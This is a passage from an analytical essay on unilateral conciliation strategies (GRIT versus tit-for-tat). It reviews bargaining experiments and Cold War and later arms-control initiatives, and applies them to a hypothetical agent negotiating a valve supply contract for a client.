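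A partner may also reciprocate only some of the time. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents each play three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their last move with a certain probability. They tested whether players would respond to small changes in that probability, as profit-maximizing players would. With the valve payoffs, steady cooperation is a player's most profitable response only if the program copies at least 80% of moves, assuming it does the opposite the rest of the time. Below that, the player does better by alternating or by always defecting. An agent whose accounts department often pays late could thus make cooperation unprofitable for the supplier even if the agent reciprocates faithfully.

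An honest announcement also lets the counterpart know a move before choosing its own. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as the program. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, compared repeated games in which players moved together with games in which one moved after seeing the other's choice. Moving in turn raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentive to cooperate was moderate. It made little difference when the incentive was very weak, because people rarely cooperated anyway, or very strong, because they nearly always did.

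Taking turns helps in those games because the second player no longer has to guess what the first will do, even though it doesn't change whether two rational players could sustain cooperation. The valve buyer can get some of this benefit by making the first 45-day payment before asking the supplier for a decision, provided the exchange is worth enough to both sides.

### Words, moves and retaliation

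Lindskold's comparisons leave it unclear which part of GRIT produced its effect, because the GRIT program communicated and retaliated while the tit-for-tat program only retaliated. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) varied strategy and communication separately. Forty men and forty women played a game described as an arms race, with six possible moves instead of two. The program followed either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and either communicated or stayed silent.

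Players cooperated more with GRIT than with tit-for-tat overall, and they cooperated most when GRIT was combined with communication. Communication also made them less likely to deceive the GRIT program. But players exploited GRIT more often than they exploited tit-for-tat, and Betz concluded that the strategy might need changes to prevent this.

That result shows a weakness in using any of these experiments to advise an agent. They mainly measured how much the players cooperated, whereas a client cares how well its own side does. GRIT could produce more cooperation than tit-for-tat and still earn the client less. Suppose the valve buyer's agent uses GRIT and cooperates in 90% of rounds, and the supplier responds by cooperating in 60%. If their moves are otherwise unrelated, the agent averages about 1.96 points a round. A tit-for-tat agent that gets the supplier to cooperate in only half the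 rounds averages at least 2.

Retaliation can limit the loss, but the size of the retaliation seems to matter. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had 60 women threaten an opponent with a ten-point penalty if it didn't cooperate. When a player carried out the threat, the opponent retaliated by 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. The opponent then began sending honest promises to cooperate.

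Players who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had faced retaliation of 5 or 20 points, but the advantage soon faded. Lindskold and colleagues thought it faded because the opponent kept its promises even when players exploited them. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, so the experiment gives little support for retaliating before making conciliatory moves. It does suggest that an agent that retaliates should do so in proportion and remain willing to defend itself once it has begun to concede.

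A party can defend itself without punishing the other side. Keiffer and Deutsch describe a 1967 experiment by Deutsch and colleagues in which an assistant responded to uncooperative players in various ways. The best response was to keep the players from benefiting from their hostility without returning it, rather than to punish them or give in. For the valve buyer, that would mean refusing an unjustified surcharge without imposing one of its own.

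The researchers had reason to repeat that experiment, because men and women were unevenly spread among the conditions and the team had discarded many players who cooperated so much that they never encountered the response under study. Deutsch (1967), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, reported that an automated version, which almost eliminated contact between experimenters and players, generally gave very similar results. This makes it less likely that the experimenters had unintentionally steered players towards the result they expected.

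In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, extortionate programs outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous programs, which let their opponents outscore them. The generous programs still rewarded cooperation and cooperated less when a player defected, unlike the unconditional cooperators in experiments of the 1960s.

### Recovering from hostility

An agent may inherit a quarrel. Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, tested whether conciliation can work after a bad beginning, in two studies with 200 people altogether. In the first study, the program opened in one of four ways:

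- It ignored what the player did for a long time.
- It never cooperated.
- It responded to the player's competitive moves faster than to cooperative ones.
- It used threats to force the player to cooperate, then exploited that cooperation.

The program then switched to carefully announced conciliation, and players became significantly more cooperative across the four groups. The long period of unresponsiveness is the closest match to the valve deadlock. In the second study, the program first threatened, insulted or challenged the players, and they too responded cooperatively when it became conciliatory.

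At the end of the second study, the program went back to competing without announcing the change, and the players became highly competitive again. Lindskold and colleagues concluded that one side can quickly change a hostile or friendly atmosphere by clearly acting out of character. This is somewhat encouraging for an agent, but it also means that a few uncooperative moves can undo a successful initiative.

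In Deutsch's repeated experiment, an assistant played a "reformed sinner", who started out aggressively and then changed course. When the assistant turned the other cheek from then on, participants cooperated less than they had with that strategy in the original experiment. An agent that has behaved badly probably shouldn't try to make up for it by accepting whatever the other side does.

These players had little time to become enemies. Osgood was concerned with hostile images that had built up over years and that newspapers, officials and allies sustained. A student who has just lost a few points to an unpleasant stranger has no career or ideology that depends on distrust, and can welcome a change in the stranger's behavior. The experiments show that announced conciliation can reverse fresh hostility, which may be all that the valve buyer needs, but they give little evidence about a counterpart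 like Dulles, who had a ready explanation for friendly acts.

### Looking trustworthy and looking weak

Advocates of firmness predict that a concession will make its giver look weak, while Osgood expected it to improve a hostile image. Lawler, Ford and Large found evidence for both in a 1999 bargaining experiment. Unilateral initiatives made the person taking them seem more trustworthy but weaker. The best size for an initiative depended on which side had more power.

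The two impressions have opposite effects on the counterpart. A supplier that finds the buyer more trustworthy has less to fear from making its own concession, but one that finds the buyer weaker has more reason to wait. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strong the buyer already looks.

Lawler's earlier theoretical work, *Power Processes in Bargaining*, also separates power from the decision to use it. It treats power as a capability that comes from the structure of a relationship, and predicts that people use conciliatory tactics more when the total power in the relationship is greater. Total power differs from the balance of power, so a buyer and a supplier that could each do the other serious damage have a lot of it even if neither is more powerful. The theory predicts that they will be more willing to conciliate than two firms that could end their relationship with little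 loss.

The kind of concession may matter as well as its size. In *Reaching for ripeness*, Barkat (2018) placed people in simulated long-running conflicts over either resources or identity, and had the other side offer an apology or economic aid. Barkat then used people's empathy, distrust, anger, aggression and similar reactions to measure how ready they were to negotiate.

In the conflict over resources, the apology improved five of the six attitudes that hindered negotiation, and economic aid did no better. The apology increased empathy in both kinds of conflict, but aid did not increase it in the conflict over resources. People who are already fighting over money may see an offer of money as just another move in the fight. If so, the valve buyer might get more from admitting that it handled last year's late invoices badly than from paying 15 days sooner.

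An apology may admit legal liability or invite a demand for compensation, and the agent would need its client's permission to make one. Barkat also measured attitudes in a role-play, and someone who feels more empathy and less anger may be happier to start talking but no more willing to cut a price by 4%.

### How far the results carry

Most of these players had only small sums at stake. Keiffer and Deutsch's players typically earned about $2.50 over 120 rounds. Critics suggested that such results might reflect how researchers usually ran the games. Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1967) took up this objection in *The Effect of Incentive Magnitude on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

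Deutsch's 1966 report gives results for a range of stakes. Pairs played 20 rounds in which mutual cooperation paid each player from one cent to one dollar (about ten dollars today).

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Cooperative choices in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 cent | 7.7 |
| 5 cents | 6.3 |
| 10 cents | 6.4 |
| $1 | 6.3 |
| $1, imaginary | 9.2 |

Players were clearly more cooperative with imaginary dollars than with real ones, though the differences among the real sums were not statistically significant. Experiments with no real money may therefore make people look too cooperative. But in a bargaining experiment at eight American and European sites, people were more cooperative when they bargained for money than for points. Results differed as much among the American sites as between countries, according to Deutsch's 1967 report. The percentages in these experiments are thus poor estimates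 of how a particular supplier will behave, though the ranking of strategies may be more reliable.

The evidence for GRIT is also narrower than the number of experiments suggests. Lindskold took part in nearly all of them, and Betz had been his co-author. Most were small. With 16 individuals and groups per program, as in the 1978 experiment, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about one standard deviation. They did detect an advantage for GRIT. But their finding that GRIT worked as well on groups as on individuals is weak evidence, because with so few players they could easily have missed a difference.

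Scripts create another difficulty. Unlike a program that follows GRIT to the letter, a real negotiator can lose their nerve, misread a response or be contradicted by a superior. A real negotiator also minds losing, so the experiments are better evidence of whether people respond to patience than of whether anyone can bear the losses that patience may bring. Santa Barbara (1972) avoided part of this problem by studying how pairs of real players arrived at lasting cooperation or conflict. But when players choose their own strategies, those who are inclined to cooperate may choose differently from the rest, so it is hard to tell whether a strategy caused the outcome.

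The laboratory setting also lacked conditions that matter in the valve contract. The players could not find another partner, their behavior did not affect their reputations outside the room, and they did not have to justify a concession to an employer. Having another possible partner could make it easier for one side to stand firm, while a lasting reputation could deter the other from exploiting a concession.

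Many more researchers have studied trust itself, so the evidence on it is better. Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, combined 212 estimates of the link between trust and cooperation. The link was stronger in games where the players' interests conflicted more. They measured conflict with the index (R − P)/(T − S), which runs from 0, where interests are completely opposed, to 1, where they coincide. The index is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4 for the valve payoffs and 0.5 for the payoffs in Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment. Trust should therefore matter slightly more in the valve example than in that experiment, which favors any move that really does build trust.

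But the link was weaker between groups than between individuals. A company's decision to cut its price may involve a sales manager, a finance department and a director, and the agent may have won the trust of only one of them. The agent should address its announcements to everyone who has to approve the reply. It should not rely on Lindskold and Collins's finding that groups respond to GRIT as readily as individuals do.

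## Did the Soviet Union answer Kennedy in 1963?

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also held off. The United States and the Soviet Union had by then been enemies for most of two decades, not a few minutes like the players in those experiments. Eight weeks later, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Supporters of GRIT often cite this as the time it worked. But Soviet leaders had several other reasons to want a treaty that summer, so they may not have been reciprocating Kennedy's move.

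### The moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union tried a unilateral halt before Kennedy did, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its own nuclear tests. By then, people around the world had begun to fear the fallout from atmospheric testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, reports that the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

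American officials did not see the Soviet halt in testing as goodwill. State Department analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted a test ban because it would keep other countries from getting the bomb while requiring them to give up fairly little. The halt still put the Eisenhower administration under pressure. Within a month Dulles, whose distrust of friendly Soviet acts Holsti studied, was asking advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". That summer, scientists from both sides agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The Soviet halt lasted about six months, and all three countries rushed through some last tests in September and October before the joint halt began.

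The Soviet step changed few American minds about Soviet intentions, but it made refusing to stop embarrassing. This fits one part of Osgood's later theory well, since he expected world opinion to work this way. It also helped that stopping suited the United States, because a panel had just told Eisenhower that American weapons should be ahead in nearly every class by the end of the year.

No treaty backed the moratorium, because negotiators in Geneva could not agree on inspections. On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a device the next day. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on 3 September by proposing to ban atmospheric tests without requiring inspectors. The Soviet Union kept testing. After its third test, Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume, complaining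 that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, formally rejected the proposal on 9 September. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

That rejected proposal was close to what Khrushchev accepted two years later. He also turned down the atmospheric ban that Western governments proposed in April 1959 and the limited treaty they offered in August 1962.

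### A Soviet concession that went astray

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries to the edge of nuclear war. On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that with Cuba settled they could solve the "far simpler question" of ending nuclear tests. Soviet negotiators had refused all foreign inspections since late 1961. Khrushchev now offered two or three a year, believing that the American ambassador Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat the United States would accept between two and four.

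Dean denied it. In his reply, the *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy wrote that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten inspections. This was already down from twelve to twenty, and Kennedy had hoped the Soviet Union would "match this motion". Khrushchev answered on 7 January that he thought inspections unnecessary and had taken "a serious step in your direction". Each leader believed he had made a substantial concession and the other had not responded.

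The two sides were closer than either knew. Kennedy had authorized his negotiators to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not discuss any number above three. By March Khrushchev was telling the British ambassador that he would add "not a single one", and in July he withdrew the offer of inspections. The offer was a real concession that reversed more than a year of Soviet policy, and it failed largely because of a disagreement about what one diplomat had said to another. This is a strong example of the noise that Mitchell and the tit-for-tat theorists worried about.

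Private contacts continued. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, met Khrushchev secretly several times to try to help the two governments get past the dispute over numbers. On 6 April, the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson suggested to the Soviet ambassador that Kennedy might send a senior envoy to Moscow, according to the notes published with *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* (1963). Kennedy and Macmillan followed with a joint letter on 15 April, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* cites informed sources who said Khrushchev's first reaction was not encouraging. But by early June he had agreed to receive American and British envoys in Moscow.

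### The speech and the replies

In *American University Commencement* (1963), a graduation speech in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union, recalled its 20 million war dead, and warned against "a distorted and desperate view of the other side". The warning resembles Osgood's idea of the enemy image. Kennedy then announced the Moscow talks and said the United States did "not propose to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere" so long as other states also refrained, and would "not be the first to resume". He added that this pledge was no substitute for a binding treaty but might help to bring one about.

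Kennedy's pledge did not cover underground tests. It also depended on "other states", not only the Soviet Union, so on a literal reading a French atmospheric test would have released the United States from it. The pledge was not binding either, since Kennedy could have reversed it with another speech.

Khrushchev later told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. *Izvestia*, the Soviet government's newspaper, printed it in full the next day, as the journalist I. F. Stone noted in The New York Review of Books (1970). According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a "hotline", a direct communications link for use in a crisis. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in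 the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the two sides no longer had to agree on inspections. He also wanted a nonaggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. The negotiators initialed a treaty on 25 July, and their governments signed it on 5 August.

### Etzioni's reading

In a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a natural test of Osgood's idea. He argued that psychological gestures, which change the mood between two governments much more than they change the military balance, had drawn similar gestures in return. In his view, the calmer mood then let the governments negotiate on issues that had been stuck for years.

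The table lists the main Soviet steps that Etzioni and others who favor unilateral initiatives have seen as replies, with another possible reason for each.

| Date in 1963 | Soviet step | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Printed Kennedy's speech in full | None obvious |
| 11 June | Let the UN send observers to Yemen | Yemen's government thought they would hinder attacks on it |
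| 15 June | Halted production of strategic bombers | Missiles were taking over the bombers' role |
| 20 June | Agreed to the hotline | The two sides were already discussing it |
| June–August | Refrained from atmospheric tests | A long series of tests had just ended |
| 2 July | Accepted a ban without underground tests | Difficult talks with China were three days away |

The Soviet decision on UN observers in Yemen is the weakest evidence. Etzioni paired it with an American decision to stop opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. But the Soviet Union had asked for the Security Council meeting that approved the observers, according to UN Peacekeeping, and the Council voted only a day after Kennedy spoke. Soviet diplomats had probably settled their position before the speech. The reason they gave, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen*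 (1963), concerned Yemen, not the United States.

The hotline is also weak evidence of a Soviet answer, because Kennedy's speech already mentioned the proposal. The newspaper is better evidence, because Soviet editors printed for their own public Kennedy's statements that communism was "profoundly repugnant" and to blame for world tension. They probably did so because their leaders wanted readers to take the friendlier passages seriously.

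More exchanges followed the treaty. In September Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon. In October he approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union, and both governments supported a UN resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. By then, though, the process was slowing.

Etzioni attributed this to the experiment's success. In passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, he wrote that the administration thought Western hopes for further agreements were too high, that West Germany and other allies were objecting, and that an election year was approaching. Soviet leaders had also begun to offer their own initiatives. The administration had to respond or spoil the mood, but if it kept responding, "it could lose control of the experiment".

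The documents that Burr and Montford collected support much of this. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly that nobody had consulted his government about the treaty. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in August that "euphoria in the world" could weaken the vigilance needed for the Cold War. We cannot know whether Kennedy would have started again after the election, because he was killed in November.

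Some initiatives continued despite the slowdown. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), points to reciprocal cuts in defense budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of bomb material, and argues that Etzioni missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson.

### Would Khrushchev have agreed anyway?

Khrushchev had wanted some kind of test ban for years. The Soviet government had called for one since the mid-1950s, and in November 1961 it proposed a ban covering the same three environments as the 1963 treaty, along with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests. Soviet interest in a ban therefore predated Kennedy's goodwill, which at most changed the terms that Khrushchev would accept. Until late spring 1963 Khrushchev refused to consider any treaty that left underground testing unrestricted, but on 2 July he proposed one.

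Khrushchev's earlier interest in an agreement also limits what the case can teach. He had been asking for one for most of a decade, so he was not a hardliner, and an agent that already knows this much about its counterpart has a good reason to go first. The case is less useful for the harder decision of what to do when the agent doesn't know.

The Soviet quarrel with China is a stronger objection to the claim, because it explains the timing as well as Kennedy's speech does. Chinese and Soviet delegations began bitter talks in Moscow on 5 July, three days after Khrushchev's Berlin speech, and were still meeting when Harriman arrived. China intended to test its own nuclear bomb, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese. The British ambassador in Washington had said in June that an agreement would depend on how the Soviet talks with China went.

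The American side had a similar motive. Wang (2020), in *The Monolith Cracking*, argues that the Kennedy administration pursued the ban chiefly to hold back China's nuclear program, using the Sino-Soviet dispute without trying to widen it. If so, the two governments were cooperating partly against a third, which is easier than trusting each other with their own security. The same may be true of a buyer and supplier with a common rival.

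Still, a leader about to break with his largest ally would want some sign that the other side would deal with him. Kennedy's speech could have given Khrushchev that sign. If so, Khrushchev acted both because the quarrel had made him receptive and because the speech led him to think it was safe.

Economic strain explains less. Stone quotes Roger Hilsman, who served under Kennedy, as arguing that a strategic imbalance, the dispute with China and too many demands on limited resources led Soviet leaders to put missiles in Cuba and later led them to the treaty. Since these pressures could lead to either a nuclear confrontation or a treaty, they do not explain why Khrushchev chose the treaty, though they make it less surprising that he was willing to make concessions to get one.

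*Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an honors thesis, compares several explanations for Khrushchev's changing policy and concludes that the missile crisis explains it better than the military balance, China or domestic politics. Khrushchev's letter of December 1962 fits that view. It came six months before Kennedy's speech and contained a larger concession, so it is about as fair to say that Kennedy answered Khrushchev as the reverse. But fear left over from Cuba cannot be the whole explanation, because Khrushchev kept refusing a limited ban for more than half a year after the crisis.

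Kennedy's pledge did not halt any program under way, because the United States was not testing in the atmosphere at the time. Officials also kept preparing to resume atmospheric tests. A list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian includes decisions on overseas atmospheric tests from a meeting held eight days after the speech. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that even a complete test ban would probably favor the United States, which was ahead.

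Under the costly-signal model, Khrushchev should have learned almost nothing from the pledge, since an American government that meant to exploit him would have made it too. The speech may have been a better signal, because Kennedy faced an election in seventeen months and could not take back a public request that voters think better of the Soviet Union. But the evidence is mixed. According to Stone, Kennedy valued a letter in which Cousins suggested that a peaceful posture would at least make Soviet attacks on American policy sound hollow abroad. An opportunist would also have had this reason to give the speech.

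Private diplomacy also preceded the speech. The three leaders had already agreed on the Moscow talks when Kennedy announced them, so the speech did not open negotiations, contrary to the simplest version of Etzioni's account. But the private approach had gone badly in April and had not changed Khrushchev's position on underground tests. Burr and Montford credit both the secret correspondence and the speech, which seems about right, because Khrushchev could take a new position in the correspondence and the speech gave him a public reason to do so.

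Suppose Khrushchev had a 40% chance of accepting a limited ban that summer without the speech and a 60% chance with it. (Both figures are invented.) If the speech could not have put him off, it accounts for 20 of those 60 percentage points, so it made the difference in one third of the cases where he accepted, and he would have accepted anyway in the rest. It would therefore probably be wrong to credit the treaty to Kennedy's goodwill, but Kennedy would still have been right to speak, because 20 percentage points is a large gain from a pledge that gave up little.

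### Who conceded more?

Stone thought the usual account, in which Kennedy made the conciliatory move and Khrushchev returned it, had the roles reversed. Khrushchev gave up his demand for a complete ban and accepted continued underground testing, in which the Americans had more experience and could better afford the expense. In return, he asked for the nonaggression pact. Kennedy told Harriman to keep the pact separate from the treaty, and Khrushchev got only a paragraph in the closing communiqué promising consultations with allies, which led to nothing.

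The administration then presented the treaty at home as a way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. McNamara told senators that it would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on an "aggressive" program of underground tests, better monitoring, well-funded laboratories and readiness to test in the atmosphere again. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, and total testing increased.

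Stone believed that this made Khrushchev look like a dupe in Moscow and helped bring about his removal in 1964. That is hard to establish, since his colleagues had many other complaints. Stone also undervalues what both sides gained, because the superpowers and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. But the bargain was lopsided. If Stone is even partly right, the United States won a large concession with a small one and then offered nothing more, which gave Khrushchev's successors reason to be less forthcoming. A valve buyer whose 45-day offer brought a 4% price cut would run the same risk if it then gave nothing more and boasted about the deal where the supplier could hear.

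### Did Kennedy follow Osgood's rules?

Accounts differ on whether Kennedy meant to follow GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's 1962 book. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy could have known the book even if Bundy did not. Bundy's claim about Kennedy's plans matters more, because GRIT is a planned series of initiatives and Kennedy seems to have planned only one.

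That step followed the rules fairly closely. Kennedy announced it in public and tied it to a wider policy of easing tension. It was small and left American nuclear forces untouched. The Soviet Union could check it easily, since American sensors had detected the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost immediately. The exchanges that followed covered arms, communications, trade and space, the variety Osgood wanted.

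The condition attached to the pledge departed from the plan, because it named exactly what other states had to do instead of leaving the response open. Kennedy's government also sent conflicting messages, with the president warning about the arms race while the Joint Chiefs and McNamara promised to win it. When the Soviets responded, the United States did not take the larger steps the plan requires. Kennedy's negotiators put off the nonaggression pact, and by autumn the administration was looking for ways to slow down.

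Kennedy never had to apply Osgood's rule of continuing conciliatory moves when the other side doesn't respond, because the first Soviet replies arrived within days. A government playing tit-for-tat could have done everything Kennedy did between June and August.

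## Did other unilateral arms initiatives work?

Kennedy's 1963 pledge reached a Soviet leader who had wanted a test ban for years. Other governments have made unilateral moves toward rivals that did not want an agreement, or that saw the move as propaganda. Five such moves had very different results.

| Move | Cost to the side that made it | Reversible and checkable? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet disarmament concessions, 1955 | Positions in the talks | An offer on paper, easy to withdraw | No treaty |
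| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons of little military use | Hard to reverse once the stocks were gone; partly open to visitors | A treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985–87 | 19 months without tests | Easy to reverse; mostly checkable from a distance | More than 20 American tests, then talks |
| American withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Weapons that the Navy and others no longer wanted | Withdrawal reversible, destruction not; hard to check | Similar Soviet cuts within eight days |
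| Russian moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, 2019–25 | Disputed, perhaps nothing | Easy to reverse; Russia offered inspections | None |

### A rival that did not want an agreement

The Soviet Union put forward a disarmament plan on 10 May 1955, and the two sides were then close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not want an agreement. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock. The United States was a hardliner on disarmament, so a bigger Soviet concession would probably have failed too.

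Soviet negotiators could hardly have known this, and it can take decades to learn which type a counterpart was. One of the documents, a June 1955 memorandum from the secretary of defense to President Eisenhower, stayed partly secret until July 1989, when the US government released it in full at Evangelista's request.

Evangelista thinks the case counts against both tit-for-tat and GRIT. Tit-for-tat treats a government as a single player and overlooks groups inside it that want more weapons. GRIT concentrates on leaders' image of the enemy, which matters less if officials want the weapons anyway. Wanting weapons and distrusting the enemy may overlap, though, since some officials probably opposed a treaty because they thought Soviet leaders would break it.

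Khrushchev also acted without waiting for a treaty, cutting the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961, according to *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998), which compares nine Soviet and American initiatives. The Eisenhower administration replied that economic conditions had forced the cuts, that troops mattered little in a nuclear age, and that the aim was to divide NATO. Khrushchev made these claims easier to believe by boasting about missiles and predicting that communism would "bury" capitalism, which broke Osgood's rule against mixing promises with threats. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserves, and Khrushchev abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before.

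Bunn and Holloway credit the softer Soviet policy with helping to bring about the Geneva summit and the treaty on Austria, both in 1955. A counterpart can therefore take a hard line on one issue but be open to a deal on another, which is a reason to try different concessions before giving up.

### Two moves that drew a reply

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defense. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares this decision with the initiatives of 1985 and 1991. It shows that Nixon gave up little. Presidential science advisers had found biological weapons slow, unreliable and hard to store, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States kept its chemical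 weapons and its much more dependable nuclear ones. The announcement also eased pressure at home, where 5,000 scientists had petitioned for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons.

Nixon's government does not seem to have discussed the decision with Moscow beforehand, but it kept its promise publicly. It began destroying its stocks in July 1971, converted the laboratories to other work, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one. The Soviet Union had insisted on a treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but American diplomats had already noticed in August 1970 that it might accept one on biological weapons alone. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

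The Soviet Union formally reciprocated by signing the treaty, but after signing it ran a large secret biological weapons program, whose existence Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Nixon's openness could not prevent this, because it showed only what the United States had done, and the treaty set up no inspections of either side. Soviet disbelief may also have contributed. According to a senior Russian scholar whom Bidgood and Revill cite, the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

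The 1991 initiative followed a failed coup in Moscow that August, which made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove similar weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush also took long-range bombers off alert and canceled several missile programs. The United States planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but promised to go ahead regardless.

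Gorbachev replied on 5 October that the Soviet Union would pull back its own short-range weapons, probably more than 10,000 of them, take about 500 long-range missiles off alert, and stop nuclear tests for a year. This was the quickest and largest reply to any of the five moves, and is the best historical example of what Osgood hoped for.

It was also an unusually easy case. The US Navy already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships, and the national security adviser called one of the canceled weapons "a terrible program". Both governments were short of money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. The two countries had signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons in July and had cooperated against Iraq the year before. Bunn and Holloway note that the Soviet Union had already begun bringing short-range weapons home from its outlying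 republics before Bush spoke.

Some of the Soviet withdrawals would have happened anyway, but probably not all. Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser recorded that many senior officials doubted the American offer and needed persuading. *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions* (Baglione, 1997) argues that neither Soviet decline nor domestic politics is enough to explain the cuts, and that the leaders themselves played a principal part. The main weakness of the exchange was that neither side had a good way to check how many warheads the other had dismantled. No treaty has limited these short-range weapons since.

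### Two moratoriums that did not

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt several times and ended it after an American test in February 1987. In those 19 months the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

Bidgood and Revill find several reasons for the refusal. American officials remembered the sudden Soviet return to testing in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". The United States was still building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own. Some officials also believed the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the halt. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had no more tests to do and wanted to stop the United States from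 catching up.

Suppose the valve supplier has just raised its prices and then proposes that both companies keep their terms unchanged for a year. The proposal appears to treat both sides equally, but the supplier gives up nothing. A buyer could reasonably refuse without having a distorted image of the supplier.

The suspicion had some basis. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 summit noted that limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons and other space-based arms. Gorbachev may still have been sincere, since a move can serve both a country's military interest and its wish for better relations.

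The United States made a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. Experts from both sides met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. They carried out a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988, and two older treaties limiting tests came into force in 1990. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (Collins 1998, quoted in Bidgood and Revill) argued that Soviet persistence "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust". But the American invitation went back to a 1984 proposal by Reagan, so the Soviet moratorium probably revived a discussion more than it started one.

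Russia's 2019 moratorium had even less effect. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and accused Russia of having already broken it. The next day President Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. He wrote to several dozen leaders about this in September, and in October 2020 he offered mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025.

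In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich argues that the moratorium still slowed the missile race in Europe for a time, since Russia deployed no such missiles on a meaningful scale before mid-2025. He does not count the intermediate-range missile that Russia fired in the war in November 2024 as a deployment. He also concedes that Russia may have lacked the factories to build more. If so, Russia gave up nothing by making the promise, and the promise did not slow the race. Governments that believed Russia had cheated on the old treaty had little reason to trust a new promise about the same missiles.

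A related offer has gone somewhat better. In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to the New START treaty's limits on long-range nuclear weapons for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries still seemed to be observing those limits informally.

### Which conditions mattered?

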